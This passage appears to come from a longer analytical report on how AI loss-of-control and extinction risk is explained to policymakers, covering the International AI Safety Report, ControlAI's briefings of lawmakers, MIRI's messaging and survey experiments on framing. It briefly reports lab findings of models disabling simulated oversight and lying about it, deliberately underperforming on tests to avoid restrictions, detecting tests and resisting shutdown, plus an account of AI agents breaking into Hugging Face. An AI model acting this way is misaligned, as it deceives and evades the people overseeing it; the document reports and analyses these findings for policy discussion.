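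Even so, AI has advanced faster than Bengio can report on it. Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done well on a reasoning test that Bengio and many others had thought out of reach, and he had to add a note saying so. The second edition, of February 2026, uses evidence published before December 2025, so when the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, it did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

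The comparison with climate change has both supporters and critics. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, the think tank IAPS's summary of a longer paper, says experience with climate change suggests that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step towards collective action. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* calls the climate panel's reports "supposedly authoritative". People who distrust climate scientists may not be reassured that AI scientists have copied their methods.

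The United Nations has since created a separate scientific panel on AI. According to United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025), it must report every year on the technology's risks, opportunities and impacts. Thirty countries nominated experts to Bengio's panel for the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, including China and the United States, whose nominee was an official from the Department of Commerce. All of them except the United States did so again for the second edition.

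### Loss of control in the two editions

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, published in May 2024, treated loss of control cautiously, calling the scenarios hypothetical and attributing the concern to "a subset of researchers". The two full editions, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), go into much more detail.

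| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of loss of control | AI operates outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control" | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible" |
| Experts' views of the likelihood | Implausible, likely, or modest but worth attention because of the severity | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention because of the severity |
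| Worst outcome that some experts take seriously | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity |
| Today's systems | Not capable of it, after "modest" advances in relevant abilities | Not capable of it, but with "early signs" of relevant abilities |

The 2026 edition no longer has a separate group for experts who consider loss of control likely. They may now be included in the second camp, but someone who reads only this edition would not learn that they exist.

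The evidence became stronger over the same period. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when challenged. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models also became better at recognising when someone was testing them. Bengio and colleagues point out that all this happened in laboratories, and that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

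Both editions explain how a system can acquire a goal that nobody intended, the step that Samuel, Ng and the Obama White House left out. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, but during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, not to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference until the coin moved. This example is as clear as the boat race, but it comes about eighty pages into the second edition, and the executive summaries of both editions define loss of control without explaining how it could happen. A minister who reads only the summary gets the conclusion without the reasoning, much as Senator Kennedy did from Altman.

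### The evidence dilemma

This leaves governments with a choice that Bengio called the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for good evidence, it may come too late for any measure to work.

Whether to act now or wait for clear evidence depends on how likely that evidence is to arrive in time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that precautions costing 1 unit would prevent a loss of 100 units. Acting now costs 1. If the evidence is certain to arrive in time, waiting costs only 0.1 on average, because there is a 90% chance that nobody needs the precautions. If there is only an even chance that it arrives in time, waiting costs about 5. With these figures, waiting is better only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 91%.

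So two ministers can agree on how likely the danger is and still disagree about what to do. The newer experiments matter most for estimating the chance of a timely warning, because a model that detects a test and performs worse on purpose makes a late warning more likely. The calculation also assumes that the precautions work, but a government without good evidence about the danger may well choose the wrong ones.

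The two editions describe the dilemma a little differently. In 2025 Bengio warned that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible". In the opening pages of the 2026 edition, he and his colleagues say waiting can leave societies vulnerable and acting too early may even be "harmful".

### What caution buys

Bengio can support the claim that loss of control deserves attention by pointing to the report's hundred or so contributors and its review by experts from both China and the West. The open letters and the hearings lacked that support. The report is also hard to dismiss as advertising, since its writers include sceptics and have nothing to sell.

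To get this breadth, he has to write that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly". That is accurate, and surveys of AI experts show the same spread, but it lets a minister pick whichever opinion suits him. The report also doesn't tell him what to do. Journalists have made its findings sound firmer. The headline of heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) announced that existing safety practices were insufficient, while the report itself said that safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations.

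The report's caution does answer one objection. Seven weeks before the summit, Matt O'Shaughnessy argued in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that claims about superintelligence rest on assumptions that politicians are badly placed to judge. One is that more data and computing power will keep producing better systems, although text might run out and costs might become too high. Another is that excelling at some tasks leads to general intelligence, although the systems of 2023 made up basic facts.

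He feared that a focus on superintelligence would affect policy in three ways. It could draw attention away from present problems, and he noted that the safety commitments the White House had just negotiated applied only to models more powerful than any then available. It could justify expensive measures, such as harsher limits on selling chips to China or licences that small firms could not afford. And it could move decisions into national security meetings, where civil rights groups are not represented.

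His doubts about progress have proved largely wrong. By 2025 AI systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, partly through new techniques that let a model do more computing before it answers. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless include a scenario in which progress stalls before 2030. Their section on loss of control sets out the assumptions and the disagreements, so it would be unfair to accuse them of presenting speculation as fact.

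Admitting uncertainty does not create more committee time, however, so it does not answer O'Shaughnessy's fears about policy. In one respect the report has moved in the direction he feared. The first edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second drops them to concentrate on "emerging risks" and leaves broader harms to others, including the new UN panel, though it still covers present harms such as fraud, effects on jobs and the effects of AI companions. Carnegie itself takes no position on such questions. A month after his article, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) published a proposal for an international scientific panel on AI safety.

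### From safety to action to impact

The names of the summits show how governments' interests shifted. Britain held the AI Safety Summit, France held an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later.

Bengio timed the first full edition of the report for the Paris summit. In their foreword, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, and Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". They wrote that there would be no adoption without safety, which makes safety a condition for growth more than an aim in itself. At the summit, the new American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, though Britain complained that it said too little about national security.

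A few days later, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle cited the report for the point that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. Harris had left this part out. Kyle's speech is the best evidence that the report helped a minister state the warning correctly. He also renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the conference and stressed its work on crime and national security, where the threat comes mostly from people.

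Two ministers wrote forewords to the second edition, and neither mentioned loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote mainly about trust, adoption and growth. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian technology minister, highlighted some technical details, such as "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises specific precautions if its model reaches a specific level of ability. He added that safety was closely tied to inclusion for India and the Global South, a priority closer to Harris's speech than to Kyle's.

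Forewords and speeches show that ministries knew of the report, but not that it changed any decision. The UK government expects panel members to promote the findings in their own countries, which gives the scientists a way to reach ministers between summits. In February 2026, more than two years after the countries at Bletchley agreed that the harm could be catastrophic, Bengio and his colleagues found that most of companies' efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary.

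## A campaign group's briefings of lawmakers, 2024 to 2026

Since late 2024 the campaign group ControlAI has briefed lawmakers on extinction risk one at a time, first in Britain and later in Canada, Germany and the United States. In a private meeting, politicians can admit that they don't know how a chatbot works, which is harder at a hearing or summit with others watching. The adviser who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians has published two accounts of their reactions. These are the most detailed first-hand record of what lawmakers find hard to accept about the risk.

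ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so it is not a neutral observer. Its head, Andrea Miotti, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down would do nothing about the danger. The group also reports on its own results and invites donors to fund more of this work. Even its stories of uninformed politicians help its cause, because they suggest that lawmakers need more briefings.

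### Forty-five minutes with a parliamentarian

Leticia García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes meetings with more than 70 parliamentarians from different parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons and a similar share in the House of Lords. The rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings with staff only.

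She estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most of these had occasionally used ChatGPT or something similar for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. This is her impression, as she did not test anyone, but it is plausible because parliamentarians have few staff. An MP typically employs three to five people, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four staff, and some peers have none. Few staff knew much more than their employers, and those who wanted to learn often said they had no time.

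ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started, so García Martínez wrote to members and kept writing until they answered. Many who agreed to a 45-minute briefing were glad to be able to ask what they called "silly questions". Several told her that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

Most of these lawmakers had apparently never heard the argument, two years after the public letters of 2023 and a few months after the first full edition of Bengio's report, so the sceptics' explanation does not fit them. Their views after a briefing are a better test. García Martínez judged those views by what the lawmakers did rather than by their compliments, because parliamentarians are polite even when a briefing has not been useful to them. One in three publicly backed the campaign.

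### Opening with the claim or with the names

García Martínez compares two ways to begin a briefing. In one, she says that AI poses an extinction risk. The natural reply is "How so?", and she then has to defend the whole argument, starting from its most alarming conclusion. As a policy adviser, she lacks the authority to do that convincingly.

In the other, she quotes the 2023 statement on extinction and hands over the list of signatories. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Parliamentarians read down the list, and one remarked that even Bill Gates was on it. She is now claiming only that these people signed the statement, which the listener can see is true. A listener who wants to dismiss the danger has to explain why so many well-informed people, including some who are building the technology, signed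 it. García Martínez says she asked herself why they did, and answers by describing how companies develop AI.

Lawmakers are therefore willing to hear her argument because of the list of names, but the list does not prove any of the argument's steps. It also invites the common suspicion that the company heads are advertising. She calls this a fair concern and points to Hinton's departure from Google and to former employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. Her reply addresses the suspicion about motives but not the disagreement among experts. A lawmaker may reasonably trust the signatories, as most people trust their doctors, and still be unable to explain what worries them.

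Once she has the listener's attention, García Martínez follows Yudkowsky's advice about inferential distance and starts with more basic ideas. Her favourite phrase is that AI is "grown, not built", which makes the same point as Russell's testimony about networks that nobody understands. She keeps the explanation short because parliamentarians need to be able to repeat it to colleagues and constituents. As evidence of loss of control, she uses a video of less than two minutes from Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems *scheme*, or secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. She also brings polls and newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep.

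Another of her arguments compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft. Companies in those industries must show that a product is safe before the public uses it, and if AI is comparably risky, its developers should have to do the same. A listener who disagrees has to say either that AI is different or that the rules for aircraft are too strict. This is a good argument for regulation, but it applies equally to a faulty medical program and a superintelligent system, so someone could back the campaign because of it without having followed the argument about loss of control.

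### What lawmakers said in reply

Many listeners had only seen AI do unimpressive things. One staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She jokes that one robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished presentation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has since written that most policymakers used to see AI as another consumer app or cryptocurrency, which made it hard to convince them that it needed more than a hands-off approach. Someone who has only asked AI for recipes misjudges what it can already do, which is a separate problem from a poor feel for exponential growth. Better products should correct that misjudgment without help from scientists.

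Other lawmakers accepted the danger but thought nobody could do anything about it. They argued that governments that had failed even to get videos of suicides removed from the internet could hardly manage something as powerful as AI. García Martínez replies that this is a reason to act before companies release the technology, since nobody can uninvent it afterwards. Her answer addresses timing, but a state that cannot control a website may also fail to control a laboratory abroad. In 2023, US senators drew the opposite lesson from social media and resolved not to repeat the mistake. Lawmakers who think nothing can be done already accept the danger, so they need to hear about a remedy that could work rather than a clearer account of the risk.

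One parliamentarian said that if a system posed unacceptable risks, the company's board would stop it, adding, "That is what boards are for!" García Martínez recommends asking whether boards always prevent harm, and finds that most people quickly see they don't. She could add that a board can only stop a danger it knows about, and that if the engineers can't tell what goals a system has learned, the directors can't either.

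Some people also assumed that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme, a confusion Stuart Russell had warned the Senate about in 2023. García Martínez explains that a system only has to work out, correctly, that its developer's intended strategy is not the best one for its own long-term goals. She suggests correcting the assumption before describing any experiments, because a listener who imagines a conscious villain will reject both that idea and the experiments.

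In the later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to. This misunderstanding matters most, and earlier audiences had also missed the same point about learned goals. If she is right about the surprise, these lawmakers lacked one specific piece of the argument and could understand it within a single meeting, as the explanation from inferential distance predicts.

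One parliamentarian interrupted her explanation of the risk to ask how to respond to it, complaining, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She has since mentioned practical steps much earlier in these conversations.

### The same meeting from the other side of the desk

Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes such a meeting from the policymaker's point of view in *Import AI 410*. He writes that people who believe AI could end the world often fail to recognise "how completely crazy they sound". He asks readers to imagine a senior policymaker who thinks about a land war in Europe while making coffee, and about trade and inflation over breakfast. On the way to work she worries about a collision between the United States and China, then reads a secret report on seventeen groups planning attacks. An earnest young person with a PhD then tells her that something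 like a god will arrive in two years, and that everyone will die unless she makes it her priority.

Even checking whether warnings about superhuman AI are true takes time that a lawmaker's staff don't have. She can't tell them to drop her constituents' medical problems. When she consults experts, some dismiss today's AI as hype, some say it matters enormously but the government should not regulate it, and some say it will probably kill everybody.

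Any action she takes will also annoy people. Restricting computer exports costs a large industry money and worsens relations abroad. A new government institute takes staff or money from other good causes. She can ask companies for voluntary commitments, but they know far more than she does and can assign many more people to the negotiations. Passing a new law would use up most of her political capital, and opponents would look for faults in it for years. If everything works, she will have prevented a catastrophe that most people had never heard of, and the young expert will thank her but say that her measures were the minimum needed to buy time.

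Clark's essay shows how a policymaker could believe the whole warning and still do very little. Acting has immediate drawbacks that other people will notice, while the benefit is that something does not happen. The parliamentarian who wanted to know what to do faced a mild form of the same problem. Clark invented his policymaker, though, so the essay does not establish how often real ones reason this way.

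### Half an hour with congressional staff

Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, reports similar ignorance in Washington. The group held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years and never had more than ten full-time employees. Its staff met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate for 30 minutes about once a quarter. Green-Lowe found it "humbling and startling" how many of these people had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks, or had never heard the case explained calmly and simply enough to want to consider it.

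In a later post quoted by García Martínez, he recalls a member of Congress who did not know that people cannot simply read how a large language model works. The head of a member's local office asked him for material to help explain what a data centre is. These conversations took place in 2025, long after the Senate had heard from Altman, Russell and Bengio, so what a few senators learned at the hearings had not reached many other offices.

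Green-Lowe's center wanted compulsory safety audits and did not call for a pause or a ban. His account gives ControlAI's some support, because a group with different demands in another country found the same lack of knowledge. But it is not fully independent evidence, since he was appealing for money to keep the center open and wanted donors to spend more on lobbying and less on research.

Congressional staff often asked Green-Lowe what some other group thought of his policy. He explains that most offices want to support a bill only if it has a good chance of passing, which depends on who else supports or opposes it. The question is sensible for someone with limited time, but staff can ask it and act on the answer without understanding loss of control. Three offices accepted the center's suggested changes to bills they were drafting, but none of those bills passed. The number of meetings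 a group gets is also poor evidence of its influence. Green-Lowe admits that even the most unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two, because it is easier for an office to humour them than to offend them.

### From 70 lawmakers to 400

ControlAI's head, posting as Andrea (2026), wrote in March 2026 that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. By August, the total on the group's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, had risen to more than 400 lawmakers briefed in four countries, and more than 30 lawmakers in Canada had backed its campaign there.

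lgonza and a co-author published the nearest thing to an outside evaluation on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Both belong to a volunteer community that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They disclosed this conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on a draft.

| Date | Briefings so far | UK supporters |
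|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 70 UK parliamentarians (García Martínez) | About 1 in 3 of those briefed |
| February 2026 | 126 introductory briefings given directly to UK parliamentarians (García Martínez) | Over 100 |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers in all countries (Andrea) | Over 110 |
| May 2026 | Over 160 UK meetings (lgonza) | 125 |
| August 2026 | Over 400 lawmakers in all countries (ControlAI) | Over 125 |

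By lgonza's count, about 48.5% of the British politicians who did not already support ControlAI's campaign when they met the group went on to sign its statement. The figure excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting, or in person before the conversation started, which is the right way to judge the meetings. If that rate applied to 160 meetings, they would have produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so of the 125 supporters would have signed before learning anything from a ControlAI briefing.

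The rise from one in three to nearly one in two could mean that ControlAI's explanations improved. García Martínez gives another reason. The first few supporters were the hardest to win, because taking a stance felt riskier when nobody else had. After 40 or 50 had signed, members introduced her to colleagues, who found it easier to join when they saw names they trusted. This is some of the best evidence so far for the fear-of-ridicule explanation. Staff and MPs had told her early on, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." They evidently expected the word to embarrass people, and that embarrassment seems to have faded as the list grew.

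She wrote in February 2026 that the message was spreading faster and faster. That may be true of speeches and debates, since the Lords debated the subject twice in January, but signatures slowed. ControlAI took about 13 months to pass 100 supporters in December 2025, roughly eight a month, and gained at most 25 more in the next five months.

To judge whether this was a good result, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for how fast it recruited supporters. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, gained the support of about 45 parliamentarians a year, while ControlAI gained about 94. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, roughly twice as many as ControlAI had after 16 months. The Pledge had a popular cause and famous supporters,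 while ControlAI had about three full-time advisers and an unfamiliar subject. The comparison covers only the speed of recruitment and doesn't test what ControlAI's supporters understood.

### What a signature says about understanding

The wording of the British statement gives reason to doubt García Martínez's view that a public stance by lawmakers is a "tangible, verifiable signal that they understand the issue". The statement first notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. It then praises specialised AI for science and medicine, claims that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

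Parliamentarians could sign the statement because they trusted Hinton, wanted the government to keep its promise or liked the comparison with aircraft. The statement does not mention a ban or name a bill, but the evaluation classes signing it as a high-commitment request, a category for which its example is public support for specific legislation. Signers took some risk of looking foolish, especially at first, but they did not have to vote against their party or give up anything else they wanted.

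ControlAI also did not track similar lawmakers who received no briefing. AI was improving at the time and constituents were sending thousands of emails about it, which could also have changed lawmakers' views. The people it briefed had agreed to come, and were probably more curious or more worried than colleagues who ignored the invitation. Writing to everyone reduces this problem, but people still choose whether to reply. A fairer test would brief half of those who accept an invitation immediately and the rest a few months later, and ask both groups in between to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off. Neither ControlAI nor its evaluators have reported such a test.

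Actions that take more effort than signing a statement are better evidence of what people believe. In February 2026 Philip Hunt, a Labour peer, wrote *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* under his own name, arguing for an international agreement. He explained that companies race because their competitors do, and that countries that put AI into their armed forces could lose control of them. His case for the danger itself relied heavily on authorities, including the International AI Safety Report, Amodei and the head of the security service MI5.

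In March, ControlAI helped Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, propose an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. Norbert Wiener's objection to relying on an off switch applies here too. The Commons had not considered the amendment by May, and the government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

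Sobel went further on 8 September by introducing a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in Britain. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes him telling the Commons that such a system would be "an entity in its own right", able to improve and copy itself and to resist attempts to shut it down. He clearly knew that the warning was about more than lost jobs or misuse. But in the passages quoted he does not explain how the system would come to do these things, so even the campaign's closest ally in the Commons may not have passed on the step that surprised his colleagues.

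Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Their request went much further than the earlier statement, and their letter is better evidence of conviction. But it also came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it cannot be credited to the briefings alone.

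The statement allows its supporters a wide range of aims, and they do not all want the same thing. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the parliamentary campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, that superintelligence posed an existential risk. She also complained that Britain was being left behind in AI development, and said success would include both serious investment in the country's own AI and guardrails on superintelligence. These two aims are compatible if Britain invests only in less powerful systems.

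The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, and bills of this kind rarely become law without its support. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, but most of the people it met were backbenchers, who do not make government policy. According to official records, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI by lgonza's count.

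## Extinction or everyday harms: the dispute over the message and the experiments on it

ControlAI kept the word "extinction" in its British statement although MPs and staff had warned that nobody would sign it. Many people who share the group's worry prefer to talk about lost jobs, deepfakes or terrorists with chatbots, because they expect politicians and voters to take those dangers more seriously. The blogger Scott Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that blunt and cautious advocates both say what they honestly believe, and both also happen to think their own message is better public relations. They can't both be right about the same audience, and researchers have run some tests of the competing messages since 2025.

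### The case for bluntness

The best-known advocate of bluntness is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. It had concentrated on technical research, but announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that public communication and policy change were now its top priority. Its staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would learn in time how to make powerful AI do what people want, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to stop building it.

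MIRI (2024) explained its tone in a communications strategy. It wants the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Legislators usually compromise, so MIRI expects them to weaken any ordinary bill into something useless unless they understand that the alternative is everyone dying, including their own children. It also believes that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Several people had advised MIRI to conserve its credibility and avoid sounding strange. It replied that plenty of other groups already did this, and that many staff at those groups agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a weaker version.

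Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took up this last point in 2025 in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks that if specialists seem ashamed of believing that AI may kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as shameful. He recalls a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning they gave was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official had a much bigger worry, that recursive self-improvement would lead to a superintelligence that wiped out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

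At that dinner the politician understood the danger and the specialists held back, the reverse of the usual complaint. But it was one dinner with an unnamed official, and Soares mentions the objection that officials may only be telling people what they want to hear.

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from the failure of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the friend had helped to draft. The legislature weakened it and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too mild to make sense. He describes it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, and argues that people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for so little. He admits that the evidence did not settle the matter, because each of them could fit it to what they already believed. The milder law that California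 passed in September 2025 hasn't settled it either. Its passage fits the friend's view, but its requirement to publish plans is the kind of result Soares complains about.

This testimony strengthens the fear-of-ridicule explanation, which until now has rested mostly on ControlAI's experience with signatures. Soares adds that some members of Congress praised his work in private, but none of them would do so publicly. He can't know his colleagues' motives, however, and someone who talks about terrorism may have made a sober judgment about what will pass. Soares thinks that people mistake their own discomfort at saying something strange for a prediction that others will react badly. If he is right, they will seldom discover the mistake, because they never say the strange thing and see how others react.

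A reader posting as Buck raised two good objections to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He warned against treating a claim as obvious when the listener does not find it so. The listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks the listener is an idiot, and will find it harder to ask why anyone believes the claim. Buck tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the idea that an AI might want to take people's things. He also thought that the dinner showed which beliefs politicians are ready to hear, but not how to express them. Soares answered that he wanted people to name the main danger as they saw it, without pretending or condescending. He wrote that it is a bit cowardly to suggest a talk about "gravity risks" when a car is heading for a cliff.

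Another reader agreed with Soares about shame but did not share his near-certainty of doom. That reader's plain message would be that the danger is real and society should do more about it. Being blunt in this sense means saying what one believes, so someone who believes the risk is 10% would be dishonest to announce that everyone will die.

### A bestseller and a call for a ban

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares gave the blunt approach its largest test by publishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that countries must jointly halt the development of general AI, perhaps with an exception for narrow scientific systems. The book made *The New York Times*'s bestseller lists, and *The New Yorker* named it one of the best books of the year so far.

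Before publication, Soares estimated that he and Yudkowsky had asked seven national security professionals for endorsements, and that five had given strong praise and one qualified support. Most of the elected officials and people working in AI they approached declined to comment. The qualified support came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI center. He doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction, but acknowledged that this might be "a failure of imagination" on his part and thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. R. P. Eddy, who with Richard Clarke had earlier left open whether Yudkowsky was a modern Cassandra, now wrote, "This is our warning."

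Professional reviewers were divided. In *The New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025) quotes Grace Byron of *The Washington Post*, who thought it read like a complaint from "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". Remarks like these are more about the authors' manner than their argument, and they give Soares's colleagues some reason to fear embarrassment.

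Some of the sharper criticism of the book's writing came from people who take the danger seriously. A reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* thought the book should be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, judged it more accessible than the authors' earlier work but less coherent, with examples that did not quite make sense and premises it did not fully explain. If she is right, even a whole book was not enough for them to explain every step of the argument.

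Other writers assessed the extinction claim. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, accepted neither side's certainty. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010 at the latest. He added that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right, and that everyone has an incentive to disbelieve this warning. He seems to have understood the case and found it overconfident but remained worried, so his response fits neither "they don't get it" nor "they get it and dismiss it".

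In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and kept under control, and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, did not sign this statement, which would have banned what they were trying to build. Its preamble covered both nearer harms and extinction, listing economic obsolescence and lost freedoms first and extinction last, so we can't tell from a signature which of them the signatory feared.

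### The case for jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for the other approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, and another works for a campaign agency. They share the scientists' concern about extinction but think that talking about it will not produce a mass movement.

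Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of death by avoiding the subject or clinging to what they already believe. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario of rapidly improving AI feels unrealistic. They also remember and engage with things that relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The researchers concede that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

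*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward counter-example, which they discuss in a footnote. It affected public opinion although it dealt with an unfamiliar and enormous catastrophe. They reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered bombed cities. This is a reasonable answer, but it implies that the lack of visible harm is the main obstacle and the fear of death a minor one.

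Their other evidence includes internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly after the statement of May 2023 and hardly changed during the Bletchley summit. In August 2025, news of a 16-year-old's suicide after conversations with a chatbot led to far more searches about AI and suicide, and searches for "AI regulation" rose as well. The death apparently interested people in regulation when the warnings of hundreds of professors had not, though searching takes little effort and the interest may soon pass.

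Trippenbach and colleagues then compared messages directly. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which of 18 messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest. A message scored well if people picked it as the strongest more often than as the weakest.

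Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health also did badly, mainly because of one message about an AI therapist, so the results do not show that messages about everyday harms work well in general.

A forced choice stops people from calling everything important, but it only ranks the 18 messages against each other. It doesn't show whether any of them would persuade someone to sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the danger to politics because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

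Many people worry about existential risk, so a lack of concern does not explain why it loses. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs.

### Whether the support would carry over

Trippenbach and colleagues expect laws won by a campaign about jobs and children to help prevent extinction too, if campaigners plan for it. They compare this to environmental policy, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually grew into one agenda. Laws prompted by chatbots that harm teenagers could require companies to test systems before release, submit to independent audits, accept legal liability and protect whistleblowers. The same institutions could later deal with more capable systems.

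Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons against warning about more familiar dangers instead. He thinks that people notice when someone's stated concern isn't the real one, and then trust that person less. He finds the strategy unnecessary because politicians in Washington have responded well to frank conversations. He doubts that there is time to lead people gradually from familiar dangers to superintelligence. He also argues that the remedies differ, since a rule against deepfakes would not stop a company from building a superintelligence, and neither would most measures against AI-assisted terrorism.

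The objection about honesty applies to people who hide what they think, not to Timnit Gebru and her colleagues, who talk about present harms because they consider them more important. Someone who worries about both extinction and present harms can say so without deceiving anyone. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that one message need not distract people from the other.

The objection about remedies is stronger. Testing before release does not help if a system escapes control while its developers are still working on it. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign could stall after winning age limits for chatbots, because the public would be satisfied even though the larger danger remained. The Take It Down Act, for example, does not cover loss of control. They can take some encouragement from Josh Hawley, who moved from familiar harms to a bill on superintelligence. But by then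 he had also heard Stuart Russell explain the danger directly, so his example may support combining the two messages more than postponing one of them.

### Three things to measure

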